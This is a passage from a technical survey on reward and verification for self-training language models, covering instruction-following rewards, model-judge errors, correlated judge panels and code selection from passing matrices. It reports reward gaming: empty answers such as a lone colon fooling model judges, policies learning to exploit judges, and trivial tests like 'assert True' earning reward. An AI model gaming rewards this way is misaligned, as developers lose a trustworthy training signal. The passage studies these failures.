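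Peng and colleagues built their training data from existing pairs of requests and answers. A language model read each answer and described constraints it already met, such as its style, and a script added a length limit based on the answer's actual length. This avoids AutoIF's absurd combinations, such as a news article of two words, because at least one reasonable answer to each prompt already exists. Another model wrote code for the hard constraints. They inspected the code by hand and found almost no errors, probably because the three types are so simple. The dataset has about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints are soft.

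During training, the code returns 1 if an answer meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, does the same for the soft constraints. The reward is the average of the two, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1. An answer with the right length and keywords but the wrong tone gets 0.5, and so does one with the right tone that is too long. Multiplying the two scores would give both answers 0.

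Before any training, Peng and colleagues tested the checkers on pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction better. Their test set is called IFBench, but it is unrelated to Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each method picked the better answer.

| Method | Worse answer breaks only hard constraints | Worse answer breaks only soft constraints | All pairs |
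|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Random guessing would pick the better answer half the time, so the scores below 50% presumably occur because ties count as failures. Code cannot distinguish two answers that differ only in style. The models did badly on keywords and length, which require counting. Even the combined method failed on more than 40% of pairs.

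Peng and colleagues then trained the pre-DPO version of Tülu 3 8B with the full method and with parts of it removed. The IFEval results are strict prompt-level scores. Multi-IF tests conversations in several languages, scored at the third turn, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints.

| Reward used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
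| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, Qwen2.5-72B for soft ones | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Training with rewards from code checks alone gave the smallest gain even on IFEval, where code can check every constraint, and it pushed the CFBench score below its starting point. This is probably because the training set contains only three kinds of hard constraint, so ignoring the soft ones discards most of the training signal. Pyatkin and colleagues reached higher IFEval scores with code checks alone by using many more kinds of constraint, which suggests that the weak result here is due more to narrow training data than to code rewards in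 general.

QwQ-32B was a poor judge of hard constraints in the test on pairs, but using it to check every constraint lowered the IFEval score by less than 3 points, so a checker that is often wrong can still provide useful reward. Peng and colleagues also noticed that the reward rose fastest in training when a model did all the checking, and they suspect a model judge is easier to exploit than code.

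Using a reasoning model as the judge takes a lot of compute. With QwQ-32B on eight processors, scoring took about 180 seconds per batch, or 80% of the training time. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts, and this smaller judge took 120 seconds per batch on one processor. The policy trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval, 4.5 points lower than the policy trained with QwQ-32B, and the two did about equally well on FollowBench.

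The method did not seem to harm task performance much. AlpacaEval scores rose from 7.9 to 22.0 for Tülu and fell by only about a point for a second model, which had started at 16.6. But both models started with much lower scores than the finished Tülu 3, the version that did worse after IF-RLVR. Tülu 3 scored 39.9 in the same evaluation, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether their reward would preserve a score that high.

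*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Meta, splits the checking in a similar way for agents that act in a simulated smartphone. It compares each change that an agent makes, such as editing a contact or sending a message, with a list of correct actions that people wrote in advance. Code requires an exact match for fields such as identification numbers, while a model judges free text. On 450 attempts that people had labelled, this combined checker agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a model judging alone. Failures made up 47% of the attempts that the model alone accepted and 1% of those that the combined checker accepted. But that accuracy depends on the human-written list, which a self-generated task would not have.

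### How often model judges are wrong

Soft constraints rarely have a known right answer, so a judge's errors are easier to measure in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones. Such checkers can reject a right answer when its format is unexpected.

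The harm these rates do depends on how many of the policy's answers are right. If 40% are right, the model judge accepts about 34 right answers and 20 wrong ones out of every 100, so 62% of the accepted answers are correct. On harder problems, where 10% are right, it accepts about 8 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so only 22% are correct. The rule-based checker accepts only correct answers in both cases.

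Gupta and Joshi conclude that model judges tend to be too lenient, though some are too strict. One reward model for mathematics accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

Judges do worse without a reference answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge without one rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a stronger one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Its errors were therefore concentrated on hard problems and the stronger model's answers, where a policy has the most to learn.

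An answer with no reasoning, such as a lone colon or an opening like "Thought Process:", can fool a language model acting as judge. Such answers passed 80.6% of the time on average with Llama-3-70B as judge, 66.8% with Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% with GPT-4o and 6.0% with OpenAI's o1. These are error rates on fixed sets of answers, and a policy that trains against such a judge can learn to produce more of the answers that fool it.

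### Why adding more judges helps so little

If judges made independent mistakes, a developer could fix much of this by having them vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested the idea with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct.

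The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

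Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The panel counts as k votes if the errors are unrelated (φ̄ = 0) and as one vote if all the judges make the same errors (φ̄ = 1). The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so they counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an infinitely large panel would count as only about 2.6 votes.

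Agreement among the models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Giving more weight to accurate judges closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct labels.

Some of the pairs are ambiguous, and Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed, so a model's "error" may be a defensible reading. But differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the main set. The nine models together were also worth only 2.0 independent votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, as they do when producing preference pairs for training.

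The votes in AutoIF's cross-check all come from one model, so they are unlikely to be any more independent than those of Kohli's panel.

### Measurable failures and research proposals

Two studies from August 2026 show how much a repeatable measurement can matter. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was based on how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed on three to five benchmarks. A method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero.

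Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore do not treat it as a direct contest. The evidence for the improvements is stronger, because the best method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

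The agents could not copy from a stronger model, and 74% of their methods trained the target model on its own outputs. But IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. The study's test for lost abilities used only 200 IFEval prompts, too few to flag a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. As with IF-RLVR, improving what the reward measured may have worsened something else.

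Several of the benchmarks use a model as judge, so the agents did not need every score to come from code, but they did need a score they could obtain repeatedly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies a task that lacks such a score, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

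The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models at general agent tasks, scored near the 50% expected by chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

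People also found the task hard. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions and filtering. The benchmark therefore covers the clearer cases, but almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested still scored within two standard deviations of chance. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

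## Grading programs with tests the model wrote

Programming avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to judge a program's tone, but the expected results can still be wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh et al., 2026) reports that only 35% to 51% of the tests that Google's Gemma wrote for one set of realistic tasks were valid. Without an answer key, a developer has some wrong programs and some wrong tests, and has to work out which to trust by running them against each other.

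### The passing matrix

A passing matrix is a table showing which programs pass which tests. The model writes several programs and several tests for one problem, and the interpreter runs every program on every test. An entry is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. AutoIF's cross-check uses such a table to filter verification functions, but in programming the aim is usually to pick one program.

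In the task from GPT-4o's faulty test, a program must return the largest position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Suppose the model writes five programs for this task. A and B are correct, but C, D and E search from the front of the list and so return the smallest such position. The model also writes four correct tests.

| Program | 1, 2, 3 → −1 | 2, 1 → 1 | 1, 3, 2 → 2 | 3, 2, 1 → 2 | Tests passed |
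|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| E (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The simplest rule, which *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls MaxPass, picks the program that passes the most tests. Here it picks A or B.

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also counts how many programs agree. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. A and B together score 2 × 4 = 8, while C, D and E score 3 × 3 = 9, so CodeT picks one of the three programs with the bug.

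On other problems CodeT avoids a mistake that MaxPass would make. One HumanEval task is to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 30 programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold, and they passed 226 of the model's tests. A group of 61 correct programs passed only 218, presumably because some of the tests contained the same boundary error. MaxPass would pick an incorrect program, but CodeT picks a correct one because it scores the correct group at 13,298 and the other at 6,780.

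CodeT's ranking rule assumes that the model samples its programs and tests independently, and that incorrect programs fail in different ways, so two of them rarely agree by chance. A misleading problem statement breaks the second assumption. One HumanEval task refers to "sum( first index value, last index value)", meaning the first number plus the last. Four programs added up the whole list and outranked three that correctly added only the first and last numbers. With one of the Codex models, CodeT failed to rank a correct program first on 53 of the 164 problems even though the model had written one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute about 80% of these failures to the model misunderstanding the problem.

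Taherkhani and colleagues give less weight to agreement by multiplying the number of tests passed by the square root of the group's size. In the example above, A and B score 5.7 and the other three score 5.2, so the rule picks a correct program.

All of these rules can fail when the tests contain the same error as the programs. Suppose the model also writes GPT-4o's faulty test, which expects 1 for the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The correct programs return 4 and fail, while C, D and E return 1 and pass. Both groups now pass four of the five tests, so they tie under MaxPass. CodeT gives the buggy group a score of 12 and the correct group 8, and the square-root rule gives them 6.9 and 5.7.

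Choosing among a model's programs by running tests it wrote can help a great deal. With 100 programs per problem, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved from 47.0% to 65.8%. On the much harder CodeContests, the share rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%. The method can also lower accuracy. When Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own MBPP programs by its own tests in *Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the share of correct answers fell from 38.6% to 35.0%.

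### How good the tests have to be

MaxPass can work even when most of the tests are wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Let p be the share of tests that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong test. On each test, a correct program then gains an average lead over a wrong one of

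$$\mu = p(1-a) - (1-p)\,b$$

As the number of tests grows, the probability that the correct program passes more of them approaches 1 if and only if μ is positive.

Rearranging the formula gives the condition p > b/(1 − a + b). For one trained model, Wang, Yang and colleagues measured a at 36.5% and b at 9.1%, so just over one test in eight would have to be correct. Wrong tests do little damage here because an arbitrary wrong result rarely matches what any program returns. But if the programs and tests share a misreading of the problem, wrong programs return exactly the results that the wrong tests require. If b were 80%, about 56% of the tests would have to be correct.

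The rates also vary between problems. A model may have a positive μ on average but a negative μ on the problems it misreads. On those problems, writing more tests makes MaxPass more likely to choose a wrong program.

### B4 and prior assumptions

*B4* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces these rules of thumb with a probability calculation. Each possible explanation of the matrix is a guess about which programs and tests are correct. The best choice is the explanation with the highest posterior probability, which is its probability given the observed passes and failures. Computing this exactly would require knowing how reliable the model's programs and tests are. B4 instead uses assumptions about their reliability, called priors, and its error depends on how accurate those priors are.

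Fan and colleagues describe two settings that control the priors. One sets the assumed probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test, and the other favours larger sets of correct programs and tests. The first matters most in the five-program example. If A and B are correct, all four tests are correct too, and the other programs each fail one of them. If C, D and E are correct, the last test is wrong and two wrong programs happen to pass it. A strong prior against such coincidences favours A and B, although their group is smaller.

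GPT-4o's faulty test reverses this. With that test included, some wrong programs pass a wrong test whichever group is correct. Three do if A and B are correct, but only two do if C, D and E are correct, so the same prior favours the buggy programs. The matrix can't show which group is correct, because it records which programs pass which tests, not what the task asked for.

In the hardest settings, B4 chose correct programs up to 50% more often than the best earlier rule and 246% more often than random choice.

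### Training on the programs and tests that agree

A bad choice at answer time costs one answer. In training, it also affects the model that will write the next programs and tests.

Lin and colleagues used a method called Sol-Ver (solver and verifier) to train Llama 3.1 8B to write both programs and tests. The model writes the problem statements, then several programs and a set of test inputs for each problem. It works out the output for each input several times, and the most common answer becomes the expected output. If at least one program passes all the tests, Sol-Ver treats that program and the tests as correct and uses them for supervised fine-tuning. It then runs DPO, using programs that failed the tests as the rejected answers for program writing and the less common outputs as the rejected answers for test writing.

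Sol-Ver requires less agreement than CodeT because one passing program is enough, but that program must pass every test. Only 45% of the problems had such a program in the first round. When Lin and colleagues let programs with any pass rate above zero serve as preferred answers, they got twice as many preference pairs, but the score on LiveCodeBench fell from 26.0% to 22.4%. A pass-rate threshold of 75% worked about as well as requiring 100%.

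The table shows the results after three rounds of training.

| Measure | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 38.6 → 41.0 | 18.2 → 27.2 |
| Expected results that are correct | 42.7 → 51.8 | 20.1 → 41.5 |
| Wrong programs that the tests accept | 12.8 → 9.6 | 20.8 → 18.6 |

Test writing improved more than programming did. For a function that converts seconds to whole minutes, the model's test gave the expected output for 3,781 seconds as 3 after the first round, 61 after the second and 63, the right answer, after the third. Programming scores on LiveCodeBench rose 9.0 points, 6.6 of them in the first round of fine-tuning. Some of that first-round gain may come from a base model learning how to lay out an answer, because the training had not yet used any failures.

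CURE, the method of Wang, Yang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning instead. They describe it as working "without any ground-truth code as supervision", meaning that it needs no reference programs. However, every training problem comes with ground-truth tests, which the algorithm uses in both of its rewards.

In CURE, a program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes. To score a generated test, CURE first sorts the programs into correct ones, which pass all the ground-truth tests, and wrong ones. A generated test that every correct program passes earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. A generated test that at least one correct program fails loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

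In the five-program example, the test on 3, 2, 1 would score 3 because it catches all three wrong programs. The test on 2, 1 catches none and scores 0. GPT-4o's faulty test fails both correct programs and passes the three wrong ones, so it scores −3. The ground-truth tests identify which group of programs is correct, which the matrix alone could not.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward that gave a test 1 point whenever all the correct programs passed it. This encourages permissive tests, since a test that every program passes also gets the point. With this reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests, compared with 36.5% under CURE's reward. Across two models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, CURE raised the accuracy of the models' programs by an average of 5.3 percentage points and that of their tests by an average of 37.8 points.

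A tester trained with CURE then supplied the entire reward for training another model, with results comparable to training with ground-truth tests. That run needed no labels, but the tester had been trained on labeled problems.

### ZeroCoder

The basic version of ZeroCoder, which Fan and colleagues published in April 2026, uses no ground-truth tests. A single model writes either code or tests, depending on the prompt. The problems are human-written and come from APPS, which has 5,000 training problems, but the method doesn't use their solutions or tests.

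Before training, the model writes programs and tests for every problem, and ZeroCoder keeps the problems whose passing matrix has rank at least 2. The rank is the largest number of independent rows, meaning rows that can't be built by scaling and adding one another. The five-program matrix has two patterns of passes, neither a multiple of the other, so its rank is 2. If every program passed every test, the rank would be 1, and if every program failed every test, it would be 0. In both cases all the programs would have the same results, so there would be no reason to prefer one to another and GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

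Rank is a rough guide. When some programs pass all the tests and the rest fail them all, the programs clearly differ, but the rank is 1 and ZeroCoder drops the problem. The filter left between 990 and 1,396 problems, depending on the model. A minimum rank of 4 left at most 428 problems and gave worse results, probably because so few remained.

At each training step, the model writes eight programs as the coder and eight tests as the tester, and the interpreter fills in the matrix of which programs pass which tests. A selector, such as MaxPass, CodeT or B4, then picks a group of programs that are probably correct. The coder's reward is 1 for a program in that group and 0 for any other. GRPO updates the coder on one step and the tester on the next.

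The tester's reward has three parts:

$$r = P + \lambda M + F, \qquad \lambda = 1.25 - 0.25\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{K}\right)$$

ZeroCoder draws one program at random from the chosen group. P is 1 if that program passes the test and 0 if it fails. M is the share of the program's mutants (copies with one small automatic change) that the test catches. F is −1 if the test cannot run and 0 otherwise. The weight λ rises smoothly from 1.0 towards 1.5 as step k approaches K, so the reward first favours tests that agree with the chosen program and later puts more weight on catching small bugs.

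A trivial test such as `assert True` earns 1 throughout training. A test that the chosen program passes and that catches half the mutants earns 1.5 at the start and 1.75 at the end.

The formula as printed can reward impossible tests. If a test's expected result is absurd, the chosen program fails it, so P is 0, but every mutant fails it too, so M is 1. By the end of training, that test would earn 1.5, as much as a good test that catches a third of the mutants. The software probably gives such tests no credit. Before training, a correct program failed 15.6% of the tests Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote on LiveCodeBench, and the model's tests caught only 6.2% of mutants on average. The average would have been higher if the tests that a correct program failed had counted as catching every mutant.

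The table gives average programming scores on four benchmarks. The two B4 columns differ only in the strength of the prior that wrong programs fail wrong tests. The untrained-tester column shows a run that trained only the coder and rewarded programs for passing all the tests the model wrote.

| Model | Before training | Untrained tester | MaxPass | CodeT | B4, weaker prior | B4, stronger prior | Ground-truth tests and programs |
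|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.0 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 19.5 | 19.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 30.3 | 33.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.7 | 32.9 | 35.1 | 36.3 | 39.8 | 36.3 | 43.2 |

The headline result for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is a relative gain of 14.5%, from 34.7 to 39.8. This result comes from the best of four selectors, and changing one prior cuts the gain from 5.1 points to 1.6. A developer with no labelled problems could not tell which setting to use. Still, every selector improved every model, which is better evidence that the method works than the best figure alone.

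Training only the coder made all three models slightly worse. Fan and colleagues conclude that the tester has to improve along with the coder, but the coder-only run also used a different reward rule. A program had to pass every test, so one wrong test could deny a correct program its reward, whereas ZeroCoder's selectors can discount that test. Another experiment gives stronger evidence for training the tester. Removing the mutant term M from the best version of ZeroCoder lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 42.2 to 35.3, almost to its level before training.

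The model's tests became more demanding during training. For a function that groups repeated list items, the model tested a single item and an ordinary list before training, and added an empty list afterwards. With the better B4 setting, its LiveCodeBench tests caught 20.1% of mutants, up from 6.2%, but the share of valid tests fell from 84.4% to 75.2%.

### Selector drift

B4's priors describe how reliable a model's programs and tests are, and training changes that reliability. Fan and colleagues use the term "selector drift" for a fixed rule getting worse at choosing correct programs as the model moves away from the conditions the rule suits. At intervals during training, they checked the programs chosen for 300 training problems against the official tests. For the fixed selectors, the share of wrong choices fluctuated and sometimes rose.

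The passing matrix would not reveal this drift, because a wrong group can agree as strongly as a correct one and its members receive the same reward. Detecting the drift requires some problems with known answers.

DyB4, the adjustable version of B4, uses ten labelled problems. Before each training step, the current model writes programs and tests for these problems. DyB4 tries 80 combinations of the two prior settings and keeps the one with which B4 most often selects a program that passes the official tests. B4 then uses it on the unlabelled problems for one step. The adjustment takes 2% of the training time, while running programs, tests and mutants takes 83%.

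With DyB4, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached 42.2, a relative gain of 21.6% over the untrained model and close to the 43.2 it reached with ground truth throughout. The labelled problems also supplied ordinary supervised rewards, so recalibration cannot explain all of that gain. When Fan and colleagues trained with fixed selectors and used the same ten problems only for supervised rewards, the scores were between 35.0 and 37.4. Recalibration therefore seems to account for most of the improvement.

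These comparisons are noisy, however. B4 with the weaker prior scored 39.8 without labels and 37.1 with ten, and there is no obvious reason why correct labels would make it worse. Differences of two or three points between runs may therefore be noise. DyB4's lead over the best fixed selector with the same labels was 4.8 points on this model, 2.0 on Qwen3-4B and 1.4 on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Ten problems also give only a coarse measurement. Each combination gets between 0 and 10 right, so many of the 80 must tie. Sets of 50 and 100 problems worked about as well as ten, which suggests that ruling out badly wrong priors is enough.

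### Testers that try to break the program

ZeroCoder is cooperative because it rewards both the coder and the tester for agreeing with the chosen group. An adversarial design instead rewards the tester when programs fail. This encourages tests that find bugs, but also tests that no program can pass, so the developer needs a way to tell hard tests from wrong ones.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write programs and another to test them, because a single model that could see its own program while testing it might learn to write easy tests for itself. The tester reads each program and writes five tests aimed at its weak points. The interpreter runs these tests on a reference program, discards any input that makes the program crash, and replaces wrong expected results with the ones the program returns.

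In Code-A1, half of the tester's reward is the share of its tests that were valid as written. The other half measures difficulty and depends on how often the program fails the corrected tests. If four of five tests were valid and the program fails 40% of them after correction, the reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If all five were valid but the program passes them all, the reward is 0.5. Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed. Once it contains tests for a problem, the difficulty half compares the new tests with the old ones, and the coder has to pass both.

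When the tester for the 1.5-billion-parameter model could read only the problem statement and not the program, the coder's average score fell from 57.0 to 55.0. One program for finding three numbers that sum to zero passed all the human-written tests, although it returned duplicate answers. The trained tester exposed this error with the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1. But overall, training with the tester's tests beat training with human-written tests by only 0.4 to 1.0 points across the three model sizes.

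In *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026), the tester writes only an input, and a program passes if it finishes without an error. This avoids the oracle problem, since there is no expected result to get wrong, but a program that finishes with the wrong answer also passes.

ACE therefore still relies on ground-truth tests to judge correctness. According to the abstract, training requires no ground-truth code, but the algorithm runs each candidate program on ground-truth tests. To enter the fine-tuning data, a program must pass at least 80% of these tests and survive at least 30% of the adversarial inputs. The final ranking gives ground-truth tests 60% of the weight.

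On CodeContests, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 41.7% to 46.7% after five rounds. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the adversarial inputs. In a separate experiment, replacing them with random tests lowered the complete method's score from 34.8% to 30.7%. But the two sets of figures can't come from the same evaluation, because 34.8% is below the 41.7% that the main results give for the untrained model.

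### Improving programs and tests at answer time

*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does not change the model's parameters or use ground truth. For each new problem, the model lists possible approaches and the ways each might fail, then writes 16 programs and 16 tests. It works out each test's expected result four times and keeps the test only if at least three of the answers agree.

The model then revises both pools for up to five rounds, using the passing matrix as a guide:

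1. It replaces programs that fail every test.
2. It rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, leaving aside tests that none pass, because a wrong test and a few wrong programs may share an error.
3. It takes the test that the most programs pass, leaving aside tests that all pass, and uses it to repair the programs that fail.
4. It replaces tests that all programs pass or that none do.

At the end, CoSPlay picks the program that passes the most tests. If several programs tie, it runs them on new inputs that have no expected outputs and picks one from the largest group whose outputs match.

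CoSPlay raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved from 22.1% to 33.2%, averaged over four benchmarks. CodeT's rule alone reached 22.9%. The CURE-trained version of the same model scored 32.9% when it chose the best of 16 programs using its own tests. CoSPlay thus matched training that used 4,500 problems with ground-truth tests, but it must repeat its extra computation on every new problem. Applying CoSPlay to the CURE-trained model raised its score to 38.6%.

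The share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%. Part of this rise may come from replacing hard tests with ones that are easier to get right, because step 4 removes every test that no program passes.

Hu and colleagues expect the method to help models of middling ability on a given benchmark. If a model is too weak, passing more of its tests is no longer evidence that a program is correct, and the revisions spread the model's errors. A very strong model has little left to repair, and rewriting its tests mostly adds noise. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 65.7% to 68.2% overall, but from 39.3% to 50.0% on Codeforces problems, the hardest of the four sets.

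### Trivial tests, impossible tests and ground truth

The table compares how the six methods treat tests that any program would pass and tests that no correct program could pass.

| Method | Trivial test | Impossible test | Ground truth used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol-Ver | Less likely to be chosen, because the method favours tests that cover more of the code and have varied results | No program passes all the tests, so the problem yields no training data | None |
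| CURE | Earns 0, while useful tests earn more | Earns no points for catching wrong programs | Tests |
| ZeroCoder | Earns 1, with nothing for mutants | Earns nothing for agreement | None, or ten labelled problems with DyB4 |
| Code-A1 | Earns only the validity half of the reward | The reference program corrects or removes it | Reference programs |
| ACE | Serves as a bad example in the tester's training | ACE discards it | Tests |
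| CoSPlay | The model replaces it | The model replaces it | None |

When every program fails a test, the test may be impossible to pass, or it may be correct and expose a bug they all share. ACE discards such tests and CoSPlay replaces them, although Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some may be valid. Code-A1 can keep the valid ones because its reference program passes them. Methods without a reference program are therefore most likely to lose a valid test when all of the model's programs make the same mistake, which is when the test is most useful.

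## Models that set their own programming tasks

A model that invents its own programming problems can write them as code instead of English, so it doesn't have to work out the expected results from the wording. An interpreter can then check whether an answer is right.

### Puzzles written as programs

Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, had models write programming puzzles. A puzzle is a function f that returns true or false, and a solution is a second function g whose output makes f return true. In one puzzle, OpenAI's Codex model asked which number plus 50,000 makes 174,653, and then solved it by subtraction. In simplified form, the puzzle and its solution are:

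```
def f(number):
    return 50000 + number == 174653

def g():
    return 124653

assert f(g())
```

The last line runs both functions and raises an error unless f accepts g's answer. The puzzle needs no answer key because f fully defines a correct answer. Unlike the list problem, whose description GPT-4o's faulty test contradicted, a puzzle has no description separate from f. If Codex had mistyped a digit, it would therefore have written a different puzzle rather than an incorrect one.

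Running the code doesn't show whether a puzzle is worth solving, however. As Haluptzok and colleagues note, a model could write trillions of addition problems and learn nothing beyond arithmetic. To encourage variety, they show the model randomly chosen human-written puzzles and ask for more. A program then removes about half of the new puzzles because they are duplicates, contain invalid code or have trivial answers, such as a whole number between −10 and 100. The model writes 128 solutions to each remaining puzzle, and the interpreter runs each solution for up to one second. The model then trains on the solutions that work, up to eight per puzzle.

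People wrote the 155 training puzzles and five worked examples for the prompt. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, then attempted 228 other human-written puzzles 100 times each. The table shows how many it solved at least once.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| Checked solutions to 95 human-written puzzles | 10.5 |
| A million checked pairs from a 125-million-parameter model | 15.4 |
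| A million checked pairs from GPT-Neo itself | 20.6 |
| A million unchecked pairs from Codex | 21.5 |
| A million checked pairs from Codex | 38.2 |

Checking more than doubled the gain from Codex's data. It also let GPT-Neo learn from a model about one-twentieth its size. But GPT-Neo's own checked data did no better than unchecked data from the stronger Codex, so checking did not make up for using a weaker model to write the data. Most of the improvement from self-written data came in the first round, with 25,000 pairs. The second round, with a million, added little, and Haluptzok and colleagues stopped there.

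### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the human-written puzzles. A single model proposes tasks and solves them, starting from one example, a function that returns its input unchanged. Each task hides one part of a triplet made up of a program, an input and the output that the program returns, and the model has to supply the hidden part.

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must find | How Python checks the answer |
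|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | Output | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | Input | Runs the program on the proposed input and compares the outputs |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | Program | Runs the proposed program on hidden inputs |

The correct program for the list problem returns the largest position, counting from 0, at which a number is smaller than the one before it. For the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, it returns 4. In a deduction task, the model gets the program and the list and must predict the 4. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the 4 and must find a list that produces it. Any such list is correct, including 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. In an induction task, it gets several lists with their results and must write the program.

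For deduction and abduction, the model proposes only a program and an input. Python runs the program and records the output, which becomes the label. Even GPT-4o's faulty program, which searches from the front, makes a valid deduction task. It returns 1 on the list above, so 1 is the correct label. The oracle problem disappears because the task is to predict what a program does, not what it should do. However, the model practises tracing and reconstructing programs instead of writing the ones users ask for. Nothing checks the descriptions in the induction tasks, so they can still be misleading.

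Before a task enters training, Python checks that the program runs without an error, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output twice. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested such a filter by training models on output prediction with and without it. They also varied the solver's reward, which depended either on the real output or on how many of the model's 16 answers agreed. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under every reward they tried. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% in every run.

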